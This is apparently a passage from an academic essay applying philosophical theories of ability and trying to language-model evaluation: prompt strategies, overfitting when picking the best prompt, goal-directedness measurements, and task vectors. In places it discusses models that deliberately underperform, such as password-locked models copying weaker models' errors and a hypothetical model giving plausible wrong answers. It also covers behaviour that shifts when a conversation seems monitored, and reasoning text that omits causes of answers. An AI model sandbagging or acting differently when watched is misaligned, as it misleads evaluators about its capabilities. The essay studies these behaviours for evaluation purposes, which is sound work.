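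One might look for a smaller basis by setting some of the weights to zero and seeing which tasks the model then fails. If it can no longer add but still translates, those weights were needed for adding. They may not be enough for adding, though. A car won't start without a certain fuse, but the fuse alone can't start it. Abilities may also share weights. When Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model's weights to move the Louvre to Rome, its text on unrelated subjects changed as well. Voudouris and colleagues say that evaluators don't have to identify the basis. To measure how fragile a glass is, we need to know that force breaks it, but not how cracks spread through it. Likewise, we can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without knowing why.

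Finding an event to serve as the trying is harder. In Vihvelin's formula, the trying has to come before the action and help cause it, as a blow helps cause a glass to break. Clarke notes that this rules out some common theories, which hold that when a person tries to raise her arm and succeeds, her trying is either the raising itself or part of it. In neither case could the trying cause the raising. Vihvelin therefore says that someone tries to do X when she comes to have an intention or desire to do X, and this causes her to start doing something she believes will bring her closer to doing X.

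The same difficulty arises for a language model if its attempt is an output aimed at the task, because an output cannot cause itself. The prompt is not the attempt either, even though it helps cause the output, because receiving an instruction is not trying to follow it. An event inside the model after it receives the prompt would fit the formula better, but such events would also have to account for things the model does that no prompt asks for. A model that answers a chemistry question in grammatical English is using an ability to write grammatically, much as Vetter's cyclist uses her ability to balance, and it would be strange to look for a separate event of trying to be grammatical.

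### Demands and incentives

Voudouris and colleagues also treat capabilities as dispositions, but their account does not mention trying. They want evaluators to estimate

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where *v* is some behaviour, *π* stands for features of the situation, and *θ* stands for properties of the system that can't be observed directly. The evaluator keeps the system the same, varies *π*, and records how the probability of *v* changes.

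Their example is arithmetic. Let *v* be a correct final answer to a problem with several steps. The evaluator might suppose that difficulty depends on the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. She writes problems that vary in these three features, gives them to the model many times, and estimates the probability of a correct answer for each combination. The model may get worse gradually as the numbers grow longer, or fail abruptly beyond a certain number of steps. The capability is the whole pattern of probabilities, though she might summarise it by the largest number of steps at which the model nearly always succeeds. She has to choose the three features before she sees any results, because otherwise "difficult" would only mean "whatever the models get wrong".

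Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition whose probability of manifesting varies with the *demands* of the task, and a propensity as one whose probability varies with *incentives*. For example, a model's propensity to give forbidden advice may depend on whether the user offers a moral justification or seems desperate, and on whether the conversation appears to be monitored. In their view, such features affect what the system is disposed to attempt but not its competence.

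Incentives therefore play part of the role of trying. Earlier we wrote the success rate as *a* × *c*, where *a* is the probability of an attempt and *c* is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If Voudouris and colleagues are right, demands mainly affect *c* and incentives mainly affect *a*. A propensity to attempt a task would then be the disposition to try that was missing from Fara's formula.

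Two hypothetical models do multi-step sums. Model A attempts every problem and gets each step right with probability 0.97. Model B gets each step right with probability 0.99, but with a plain prompt it attempts only 80 per cent of the problems. If the prompt adds that the answer matters, it attempts them all. The table gives their success rates.

| Steps | Model A, either prompt | Model B, plain prompt | Model B, told that the answer matters |
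|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

With the plain prompt, model A looks better than model B on short problems and worse on long ones. An evaluator who varied only the number of steps might conclude that B is careless but better able to handle long problems. Varying the incentive as well shows that B is better at every length and was not always trying.

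The method works here because the evaluator found an incentive that made a difference. Suppose model C would get every problem right if it tried, but it tries on only 86, 74 and 54 per cent of problems at the three lengths and otherwise writes a plausible wrong answer. If none of the incentives she thinks of changes this, C produces the same numbers as A. This is plausible, since people also give up more often on longer sums. Demands can therefore affect whether a system tries, and accuracy may fall with problem length partly because the system gives up more often.

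Voudouris and colleagues say that a model may be "internally capable" of, for instance, working out how to make a harmful chemical, even if it never shows this behaviour in any test that evaluators may ethically run. An evaluator could vary the demands of harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolate to the dangerous one. Voudouris and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks share. If the extrapolation is sound, it supports a claim about *c*, how often the model's attempts would succeed. But if the model would refuse the dangerous task whatever the incentive, its probability of success is zero at every level of difficulty and so does not vary with demands. To call it capable, we have to count only the runs in which it would be trying.

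## Ability as success by some available option, and the choice of prompts

Every version of the analysis so far depends on what would happen if S tried to do X. But people often do one thing by trying to do another, and sometimes that is the only way they can do it. Harding and Sharadin mention someone who can dance but gets nervous and flails about if she tries to. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe David, a healthy man who can breathe normally for the next five minutes but would breathe oddly if he tried to, because he would concentrate on his breathing. The conditional is false of both, although both have the ability.

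Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but let S try something else. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions that are practically available to S. Then

$$S \text{ can do } X \iff \text{for some } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A},\ S \text{ would do } X \text{ if } S \text{ tried to do } A$$

David would breathe normally if he tried to get on with writing a paper, and the dancer might dance if she tried to keep up with her partner. In most everyday cases A and X are the same action, so the new analysis agrees with the old one where the old one works.

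The new analysis also succeeds in some cases where the old one fails. Suppose an electrician has wired the two buttons of a lift the wrong way round, so that "1" takes John to the basement and "B" takes him to the ground floor. If he tried to reach the ground floor, he would end up in the basement, and vice versa. The old analysis implies that he cannot reach either, although he is about to press a button and will arrive at one of them. On the new analysis he can reach either, because he could try pressing either button.

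Austin's missed putt can be treated similarly. A golfer aims to the left of a tree and a freak gust carries the ball away, but he would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right. This treatment works only when there was something better to try. When the basketball player Stephen Curry is too tired to get past his defender, Mandelkern and colleagues say that he was unable to make that shot. If he merely lost focus, they suggest that he failed to try a more specific action, such as a throw with a particular arc and spin. It is hard to find such an action for a language model that fails on one run and succeeds on the next with the same prompt. For those cases the analysis still needs "would probably" in place of "would".

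### What makes an action available

Nearly everything now depends on which actions are available. The rule of thumb in *Agentive Modals* is that an action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X or of not doing X. Someone with Lehrer's phobia could not reasonably decide to take a red sweet, so he cannot take one, even if he would take one if he tried. Which actions are available also depends on context. John turns down Ann's dinner invitation, saying he isn't able to come because he is going to a film. Ann replies that he is able to, since he can skip the film. Both statements sound true, because Ann's reply puts dinner back among the things he might decide to do.

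The agent also has to know that the action is a way of doing X. Suppose Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons, and one of them wins a prize, but she has no idea which. If every press counted as available, the analysis would imply that she can win. To show that this is wrong, Mandelkern and colleagues put her in a falling plane where one button turns on the autopilot and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, Lizzie should not say "I can".

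Yet a bystander who knows the panel would be right to say that Lizzie can win, because she only has to press the seventh button. *Agentive Modals* therefore distinguishes two readings of "can". The subjective reading depends only on what the agent knows about her situation, while the objective reading depends on all the relevant facts. The burglar who doesn't know the combination cannot open the safe on the subjective reading, but he can on the objective reading, by dialling the right numbers.

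On the objective reading, ability still requires skill. Smith, an expert darts player, hasn't noticed that his darts are slightly heavier than usual. He can hit the bullseye, since he only has to compensate for the weight. Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board, cannot hit it, whatever anyone tells her about the weight.

### Cards, safes and rival theories

Anthony Kenny's card example is a good test of any theory of this kind. Kenny can draw a card that is red or black from a face-down pack, because every card is one or the other, but he cannot draw a red one or a black one except by luck. So the ability to do X or Y does not imply the ability to do X or the ability to do Y. The new analysis breaks this rule if it uses Stalnaker's single closest world. In the closest world where Kenny tries to draw a card, the card has some colour, so either "he can draw a red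 card" or "he can draw a black card" must be true. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this for a particular draw and say that it is indeterminate which of the two is true. For general abilities, they say that neither is true, because nobody can normally draw red on request or normally draw black on request. Putting the chance inside the conditional gives Kenny's result more directly, since his chance of drawing a red or black card is 1 and his chance of drawing a red one is a half.

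But the knowledge requirement has to stay. If the third card from the top happens to be red, he would certainly draw a red card by taking it, and he could try that as easily as the burglar could dial the right combination.

Other theories of ability face the same question about knowledge. John Maier, in *The Agentive Modalities* (2015), explains ability in terms of options instead of a conditional. Options are the things an agent is in a position to do then and there, and someone has a general ability to do something if she normally has the option of doing it. Opening the safe doesn't seem to be one of the burglar's options, but this doesn't follow from Maier's theory, because he leaves the notion of an option unexplained. David Lewis, in an outline published posthumously in 2020, proposed that ability is the absence of obstacles. Whether the burglar can open the safe then depends on whether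 ignorance counts as an obstacle, as things like locked doors and chains do.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and Possibility*, argues that ability statements have two readings. On one, accidental success is enough, so the burglar can open the safe and Kenny can draw a red card. On the other, they can't, because accidental success isn't enough. *mystery agency* describes a demanding sense of "can" that requires every precondition of the act, internal or external, to be in place. In this sense, a man whose phone battery is dead can't consult the map on it, even though he knows how to use it. Knowing the combination is presumably an internal precondition of opening the safe.

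Jaster seems to avoid the question, because on her theory ability depends only on how often an agent succeeds across the relevant situations in which she intends to. Kenny draws a red card in half of them. If the combination is three two-digit numbers, the burglar opens the safe in about one in a million. But suppose he always begins with his own date of birth, and the owner happens to have chosen the same date. He then opens the safe at once in every situation where he intends to if we hold the combination fixed, but hardly ever if we let it vary. We have to choose which situations are relevant, and our choice will reflect whether we think a lucky habit is enough for ability.

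### Does "available" already mean "can"?

Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the new analysis fails for the same reason as the old one. People can have a phobia without realising it. Suppose Larry has Lehrer's aversion but doesn't know it. After thinking it over, he reasonably decides to take a red sweet. Taking one is then available to him, and he would take one if he tried, so the analysis implies that he can take one. But when the moment comes, he cannot try.

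One could require that Larry be able to try, but then van Inwagen's dilemma returns. On the usual understanding, trying to do something is acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the agent succeeds, rather than a separate act that comes before it. Kittle therefore argues that explaining what makes trying available already explains ability, so the conditional adds nothing to the explanation.

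Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, object that the best recent theories of this type take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, such as moving a hand. They think this is acceptable for a theory of what sentences with "can" mean, but not for a theory of what ability is. They add a pessimistic induction that probably no conditional approach will succeed, since all of them so far have had this problem. Mandelkern and colleagues concede that facts about ability may influence what is available. They say they want to clarify the notion of ability, not reduce it to something else.

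The complaint has less force for language models if the things to be tried are prompts. According to *Agentive Modals*, a lift can carry three thousand pounds because it would do so if an operator tried loading it with that weight and pressing "up", much as Moore explained what a steamship can do by what it would do if its crew chose. Similarly, a model can do X if some permitted prompt would get it to succeed, which assumes only that users can type or paste text. Kittle objects that this treatment doesn't work for everything, since an asteroid on course for the earth is able to cause a mass extinction even if no human action would bring one about. But a language model produces no text until a person or a program runs it on some input, so there is always something for a user to try.

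### One strategy for all queries, or a prompt for each

"Some prompt makes the model do it" is ambiguous when a task contains many queries. It may mean that a single prompting strategy works for all of them, or that each query has some prompt that works for it. Writing *π* for a strategy, *q* for a query and *p* for a prompt that carries the query, the two claims are

$$\exists \pi\, \forall q:\ \text{the model succeeds with } \pi(q) \qquad\qquad \forall q\, \exists p:\ \text{the model succeeds with } p$$

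Suppose a model answers every multiple-choice question with whichever letter the user suggests. On an exam with four options and the right answers spread evenly among them, it scores 25 per cent if the user adds "I think it's A" to every question. But for each question there is a prompt that gets the right answer, namely the one that suggests the right letter. So on the second reading, this model can pass a multiple-choice exam in any subject.

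The second reading is far too generous even when no prompt hints at the answer. Suppose a model at temperature zero chooses its answers based on incidental details of wording, so that each rewording is in effect a new guess among the four options. With ten wordings per question, the probability that at least one produces the right answer is $1-0.75^{10}$, or about 94 per cent.

When we talk about people's abilities, we let the action vary with the situation. A fluent Greek speaker, for example, does something different in every conversation. On the analysis in *Agentive Modals*, an agent has the general ability to do X if in enough normal situations there is *some* available action by which the agent would do X. The order of "in enough situations" and "some action" matters even in ordinary talk. If we reverse it, "John can speak Greek" means that there is something John could do now, such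 as taking lessons, after which he would normally speak Greek. Any healthy person can speak Greek in that sense, and an ape can't. A fluent speaker finds the right words herself, so her choices are part of the ability we credit her with. When a user chooses a new prompt for every query, some of the credit may belong to the user.

So evaluators should ask for a single strategy, but they also need to limit which strategies count. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. One such function looks up the correct answer and writes it into the prompt. Another picks whichever of the ten wordings works for each question. If every function counts, then whenever each query has a prompt that works, some strategy works for all of them, so the two readings are equivalent. The strategy has to be one that somebody could apply without already knowing the answers.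 A fixed template meets this condition, and so does a program that clarifies questions without solving them.

Hints are harder to classify. One that rules out two of the four options doubles a guesser's score from 25 to 50 per cent, and a good evaluator would not call that eliciting knowledge of chemistry. The case of Smith and Susie suggests a rough test, which is whether the help benefits someone without the skill just as much. Telling Smith to allow for the weight of the dart makes him hit the bull but does nothing for Susie, so his success depends on his existing skill. Pushing the dart into the board for them would work equally well for both. Likewise, if a prompt raises a very weak model to the same score as a strong one, the prompt's writer probably deserves most of the credit. The test is useless for tasks so easy that the weak model could do them anyway. Harding and Sharadin instead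 count only outputs directed at the task, which excludes prompts that dictate the answer and makes the notion of trying essential to their account.

### Who has to know the prompt

When a good strategy exists but nobody knows what it is, the two readings of "can" give different answers, as they do for the safe, and there are good reasons to care about both. A hospital that wants software to read its scans is in the same position as the crew on the falling plane. It doesn't help the hospital that some prompt would get the model to read the scans correctly unless somebody can say which prompt. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon has to consider the objective reading, because a prompt that nobody knows today may be on a public forum next month.

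The number of attempts also matters. Lizzie is allowed only one press. If she could press all the buttons without penalty, she would know a way of winning, which is to press them one after another, so she could win even on the subjective reading. The burglar could try a million combinations at ten seconds each in about four months of nonstop work. Users of a language model usually get as many attempts as they can pay for, and there may be a great many users. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular prompt, someone who makes a hundred attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a million people who make a hundred attempts each will find it about a hundred times. This assumes that they recognise success, which is easy for a program that either runs or crashes but not for a recipe that only a chemist could check.

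By contrast, no number of users could guess a random password of five tokens. A developer might therefore reasonably release a model that only such a password would unlock, if she trusts whoever holds the password and the weights stay private.

### Availability as probability

Harding and Sharadin's own suggestion about available actions stays closer to the original analysis, because it concerns what the model does rather than what the user does. They propose that, given a particular input, an action is available to a text-only model to the extent that the model is likely to produce outputs that would carry it out. If a model responds to some prompt by attempting a sum with probability 0.7 and refusing with probability 0.3, then attempting the sum is available to degree 0.7. The model can do X if some action is sufficiently available and the model would typically do X if it tried that action.

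The proposal gives a sensible result for the imaginary model whose refusal training worked perfectly. No input gives any real probability to outputs that would carry out the request, so the model has no suitable action available and cannot produce hate speech. This result doesn't depend on what the model would do if it tried.

The probability reading also handles a case that Kittle uses against Chisholm, who proposed a similar repair in 1967. Chisholm required that S would bring about the result by undertaking some action, and that no earlier cause ruled out S's undertaking it. Kasumi is choosing between a bike ride and a novel. Unknown to her, a shop has entered her in a prize draw, and there is a 0.01 per cent chance that she will get a phone call in five minutes telling her she has won a car. She would then only have to confirm her details. Chisholm's conditions are met, since it is possible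 for her to confirm them and doing so would secure the car, but securing it is plainly not in her power. For a model, the counterpart of the phone call is a very unlikely first token that would lead to a competent answer. An action that depends on such a token is hardly available on the probability reading.

As a general account of what agents can do, however, the proposal conflates being unlikely to do something with being unable to do it. The honest cashier is very unlikely to empty the till, though able to. A model that has just received a chemistry question is very unlikely to reply by translating a Finnish letter, though it might translate the letter perfectly if asked. To credit the model with that ability, we have to consider its responses to other prompts, which brings back the requirement that some permitted prompt would get it to try.

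Availability also depends on how we describe the actions. If the model solves a problem by any of twenty methods with probability 0.05 each, no particular method is very available, but solving the problem is certain. If we choose the description "adding the numbers correctly", the availability of the action is the success rate, and the conditional adds nothing. This is a numerical version of van Inwagen's dilemma. If we choose "writing down a number", availability is close to 1 for almost any model, and the conditional tests only how often the number is right. The proposal adds something only if we pick a description in between, such as "attempting the sum", and can tell which outputs fit it.

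### The best of fifty prompts

Whichever way we understand availability, an evaluator has to search for a strategy that works, and the best strategy may differ from model to model. Kittle imagines two people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both would fail a test held in silence. Kittle uses the example to argue that no fixed set of "normal conditions" settles what people can do in general. Harding and Sharadin similarly hold that a fair comparison of models should test each one in the conditions where it does best, even if these differ.

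This advice has a statistical trap. Suppose an evaluator tries fifty strategies on the same 20 questions, and that the model's true success rate is 50 per cent with every one of them. On average a strategy gets 10 questions right, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 2.2. A given strategy has only a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. But the chance that at least one of the fifty does is $1-(1-0.0207)^{50}$, about 65 per cent. Let $t_k$ be the probability that one strategy gets at least *k* questions right. The expected score of the best strategy is then

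$$\sum_{k=1}^{20}\left[1-(1-t_k)^{50}\right] \approx 14.9$$

which is about 75 per cent of the questions. An evaluator who reports that figure has overstated the model's success rate by 25 points, and no strategy she tried would achieve it on new questions.

Trying more strategies increases the error. With five hundred strategies, the expected best score rises to about 83 per cent, although the model is the same and no strategy is any better than before. Testing on more questions reduces the error, so with fifty strategies and 200 questions the expected best score is about 58 per cent. These figures treat the strategies' results as independent. In practice, similar wordings tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes the error smaller. If all fifty strategies always produced the same answers, there would be no error.

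The evaluator can fix this by choosing the strategy on one set of questions and measuring it on another. The luck that helped a strategy win on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so in this example its expected score there is 50 per cent, whichever strategy won. The second set should be large, since a score on 20 fresh questions still has a standard deviation of 11 points, against 2.5 points for 400. The evaluator also has to use the second set only once. If she dislikes the result and tries another strategy on the same questions, she is choosing by luck again.

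Fresh questions do not help the evaluator find the best strategy. Suppose that one of the fifty has a true rate of 80 per cent and the other forty-nine have 50. On 20 questions, the good one beats all the others outright only about 63 per cent of the time. If she picks a lucky one instead, its score on the fresh questions will correctly show that it is mediocre, and she may conclude that the model can't do the task, even though it could with another strategy on her list. With 200 questions for choosing, the good strategy would average 160 right answers and the best of the rest about 116, so she would almost certainly pick it. She would still know nothing about strategies she hadn't thought to try.

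## What trying could be in a prompted model

To measure how often a model succeeds when it tries, an evaluator has to know which runs count as attempts. So far it has been enough to count any output aimed at the task, but it isn't obvious what it means for a program's output to be aimed at anything. Philosophers of action disagree about what trying is in people, and their disagreements suggest some tests for anything proposed as trying in a model.

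### Trying in people

In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig takes "she tried to open the door" to be short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". She may have turned the knob or pushed the door with her shoulder. On this account, the word "tried" only connects what she did with what she intended, and no separate event of trying happens alongside the turning or the pushing.

Other philosophers think trying is an event of its own kind, an act of will behind everything we do on purpose. H. A. Prichard held in *Acting, Willing, Desiring* that to move one's hand is to perform a mental activity. McGinn argues in *Action and Trying* that, strictly, all we ever do is try, and that the rest is beyond our control. The best evidence for acts of will comes from people who try to move but fail. William James described a patient with no feeling in his arm who, with his eyes shut, thought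 he had raised it, though someone was holding it down. In one of Ludwig's cases, a drug has paralysed a man's muscles without his knowledge, so they don't even twitch, yet it still seems right to say he tried to move.

Ludwig doesn't think this requires an act of will. The man began to carry out his intention, and that counts as a "doing" in the formula, since sleeping and falling over are also things people do. *Acting, Willing and Trying* also rejects acts of will, and interprets tryings as ordinary bodily movements even in such patients.

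The conditional analysis can't use every account of trying. Ludwig mentions David-Hillel Ruben's proposal that someone tried to do X if she would have done X intentionally given the same attitudes, enough skill and no obstacles. "Enough skill" is very close to "ability", so an analysis that explained ability in terms of trying, and trying in Ruben's terms, would be circular.

Ludwig also discusses an offer of a million euros to anyone who tries to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not they manage it. Whoever makes the offer needs rules for paying out. A runner who collapses over the line after 5:10 has probably earned the money, and someone who stays on the sofa has not. The stopwatch can't settle the matter, because an elite runner might beat five minutes on a training run without giving the time a thought. Nor can having heard the offer, because everyone heard it. Something that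 plays the part of trying in a language model should meet similar conditions:

1. It can be present when the model fails.
2. It is absent when the model refuses.
3. An evaluator can identify it without checking whether the model succeeded.
4. It can vary from run to run while the instruction stays the same.

Being instructed fails at once, because a model that refuses has received the instruction too.

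### Outputs that look like answers

The simplest candidate for trying is producing an output that has the form of an answer. If the query is a sum, any number counts as an attempt and an apology does not. This candidate meets all four conditions. A wrong number still counts as an attempt, a marker can recognise a number without doing the sum, and the same prompt may produce a number on one run and an apology on the next. An evaluator probably needs nothing more for a model that either answers or openly refuses.

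It is too generous in other cases. UNIFORM outputs random tokens, so it sometimes prints a number. Ludwig's formula requires an intention as well as a doing, and we can't infer an intention from the form of an output. Errors are slightly better evidence. If a model gives 115 as the sum of 58 and 67, it has probably added the digits and dropped a carry, whereas an answer of 3 doesn't suggest this. Many errors of the first sort are good evidence that the model is adding. But a password-locked model's errors would look just as genuine, because it has learned to copy them from a weaker model.

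Agents raise a further problem because some of the many steps they take before producing a result may be preparation rather than trying. Ludwig points out that someone who buys paint in order to paint his house is not yet trying to paint it. He suggests that an attempt includes only the steps that belong to what the person intends, so painting includes moving paint from the can to the wall but not moving the can to the house. An evaluator can't consult an agent's intention and has to draw the line herself. Suppose that an agent is told to break into a test server. In 100 runs it scans the server and stops 50 times, goes further and fails 30 times, and gets in 20 times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if scanning counts as preparation and 20 per cent if scanning is already an attempt.

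### Plans in the reasoning text

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, so one might say that a model tries when its reasoning contains a plan for the task. This would distinguish trying from succeeding, because a plan can fail, and from refusing, because a refusal normally contains no plan. An evaluator can also read the plan before the model answers. Plans vary between runs with the same prompt. However, the reasoning text may not reflect the process that produces the answer.

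In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their reasoning justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test by adding hints to questions for reasoning models. When a hint had evidently changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. These results show that reasoning text can leave out a cause of the answer, but not that the steps it contains have no effect. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether the steps affect the answer in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. This often changed the answer on some tasks and rarely did on others.

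A model's written reasoning sometimes strongly influences what it does next. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model steer through a maze. Once it had written its reasoning, the probability of one particular move was close to 1. But a model, like a person, may also fail to carry out its plan. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build two towers of equal height from blocks it could measure only roughly. It measured each of five blocks once, and one reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. The model then wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would proceed for now, and it built a poor pair of towers.

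Requiring a written plan for trying would also rule out too much. Models that answer directly would never count as trying, and neither would a person who catches a falling cup.

### Effort

McGinn's *Trying* quotes a dictionary that defines trying as making "an attempt or effort". But a person can attempt something without effort, such as lifting a finger, and Wittgenstein said that when he raised his arm he did not usually *try* to raise it. The conditional analysis has to use the word more loosely, so that an able-bodied person who simply raises her arm counts as trying to raise it. Otherwise we could not use such cases to say what happens when she tries.

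For a language model, the obvious measures of effort are the length of its output and how long it keeps going. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, compared such measures with what five models reported about themselves. Before each task they asked the model to rate its motivation from 0 to 100, and afterwards they had another language model rate the result on seven qualities, including effort. Reported motivation correlated with rated effort at 0.31 to 0.44, depending on how they asked the question, but with length at only 0.18 to 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 means that reported motivation accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in length.

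Nahum and colleagues also put short statements in front of the task. Telling a model that the task was meaningless reduced its rated effort, its performance and the length of its output. Promising it $1,000 or appealing to its sense of purpose had mixed effects. Rated effort is hard to separate from success, because the same judge rated effort and quality from the same text, and a poor answer may look lazy.

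Length doesn't have that problem, but a model may reason for pages about whether to help and then decline. Outputs can also be long for no good reason. Everitt and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. And a model that answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" has tried, in the sense the analysis needs, with a single token. So effort isn't what makes an output an attempt, though more effort often makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

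### How far models use their capabilities

Everitt and colleagues set out to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares three results:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

Here *R* is the model's average result on a task, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the expected result if the model fully used its capabilities. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, even if those capabilities are modest and the result is poor.

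$R_c$ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a model would do if it made full use of its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by breaking each task into subtasks and testing the model on those separately. All the tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement of a block varied randomly around its true height, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the model could take any number of measurements.

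| Task | What the model had to do | Subtasks tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower it could from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Say how to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, calculating heights, picking the best division |
| Plan and execute | The same, and then build the towers | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
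| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All of the above |

For the tallest tower, the researchers first have the model estimate the heights of single blocks, with no other task, and record its errors. A simulation then takes a set of blocks from the main task and adds one of these errors, drawn at random, to each true height. It picks the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is $R_c$.

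Suppose there are four blocks. A tower of two blocks picked at random averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17 cm. If the simulation gives 16.8 cm for some model and its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67, which means it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that it was capable of.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they seemed to fall a little short on information gathering and on the combined task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than the others on the larger task that included building, so their goal-directedness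 was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

The most telling result is that every model measured each block fewer times when the heights were a step in a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. This matters a good deal because the readings are so rough. If a model measures a 9 cm block and an 8 cm block once each, the shorter one will look taller about 20 per cent of the time. If it measures each ten times and averages the readings, that happens about 0.4 per cent of the time. So whether the model "would pick the taller block if it tried" depends on how hard we suppose it is trying, which the conditional analysis doesn't specify.

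The shortfall could have other explanations, such as the length of the conversation, which can make models perform worse. To check this, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the undivided task, although the length hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash in some cases. The researchers also measured persistence by the number of measurements a model took on the simple height task and by whether it started again after its tower of 15 blocks fell. Both measures ranked the models much as the main tasks did, except that the Gemini models were out of order on the second.

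They then added a line to Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved the towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its errors in measuring single blocks implied it could. Encouraging a model in its prompt therefore doesn't ensure that it does its best.

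The study found slack in models that had no evident reason to hide anything, on tasks with at most five blocks. The models are old by now, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. A deeper limit is that a subtask reveals a capability only if the model does its best on it. Everitt and colleagues assume that models come closer to doing their best on small tasks than on large ones, but a model that held back equally on both would score 1. Goal-directedness is also an average calculated from results, so it doesn't show whether the model was trying on a particular run, though the number of measurements can give a hint.

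### Task vectors and function vectors

Perhaps trying is something inside the model, such as a representation of the task that steers the output. Researchers have found states that look like this. A prompt can convey a task by example. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model will probably continue with "small". The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. In 2023 Roee Hendel and colleagues copied the list for the last arrow at a middle layer. They ran the model on a new word and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the list for that arrow with the copy. With a copy from the prompt above, the model would tend to continue "early →" with "late". They called the copied list a task vector. When they pasted it into a prompt whose examples showed a different task, the model mostly performed the task from the copied list.

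Eric Todd and colleagues extracted similar objects in the same year, which they called function vectors. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. First they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer conveyed the task. Then they restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. A few heads made most of the difference. If *A* is the set of those heads and $\bar a_j$ is the average output of head *j* over many prompts that show the task, the function vector is

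$$v = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j$$

Adding *v* to the model's activations at a suitable layer made the model perform the task when given only a single word, and sometimes in the middle of ordinary prose.

An inserted vector resembles trying in that it changes what the model does without changing the text of the prompt, and the model may still get the answer wrong. But the method selects heads by their effect on the probability of the right answer, so it is of little use for tasks the model never gets right, which are the tasks where an evaluator would want to know whether the model tried. A task can also have more than one vector. In 2025, Guy Davidson and colleagues extended the method to prompts that describe a task in words, and found that the resulting vectors relied on partly different components from those extracted from examples.

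Refusals are the greater difficulty. A model that declines to write malware but helps with other programs must in some way represent what the user asked for, and that representation helps cause the refusal. Theories that define an intentional action by its mental causes face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Donald Davidson's story of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. One popular answer is that the desire must also guide the movement, as it happens, towards what the person wants. By the same reasoning, a representation of malware that triggers a refusal is not an attempt to write malware, because it doesn't guide the output towards malware.

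Mistakes can help show whether a representation guides behaviour. Arghal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a maze and had it move one square at a time towards a goal. They trained probes, which are small programs that predict facts from a model's internal numbers, to recover the map. The probes recovered a coarse version, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. A move that was wrong on the real map but right on the recovered one would be good evidence of a failed attempt. However, a probe may recover information that the model doesn't use to choose its move.

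Before the model reasoned, its internal numbers held broader information about the maze and plans several moves long. After it reasoned, they were more about the next move. It was also not always clear what the model was trying to do. One maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. One could say that it was trying to reach the goal and got distracted, or that for a few moves it was trying to get the key.

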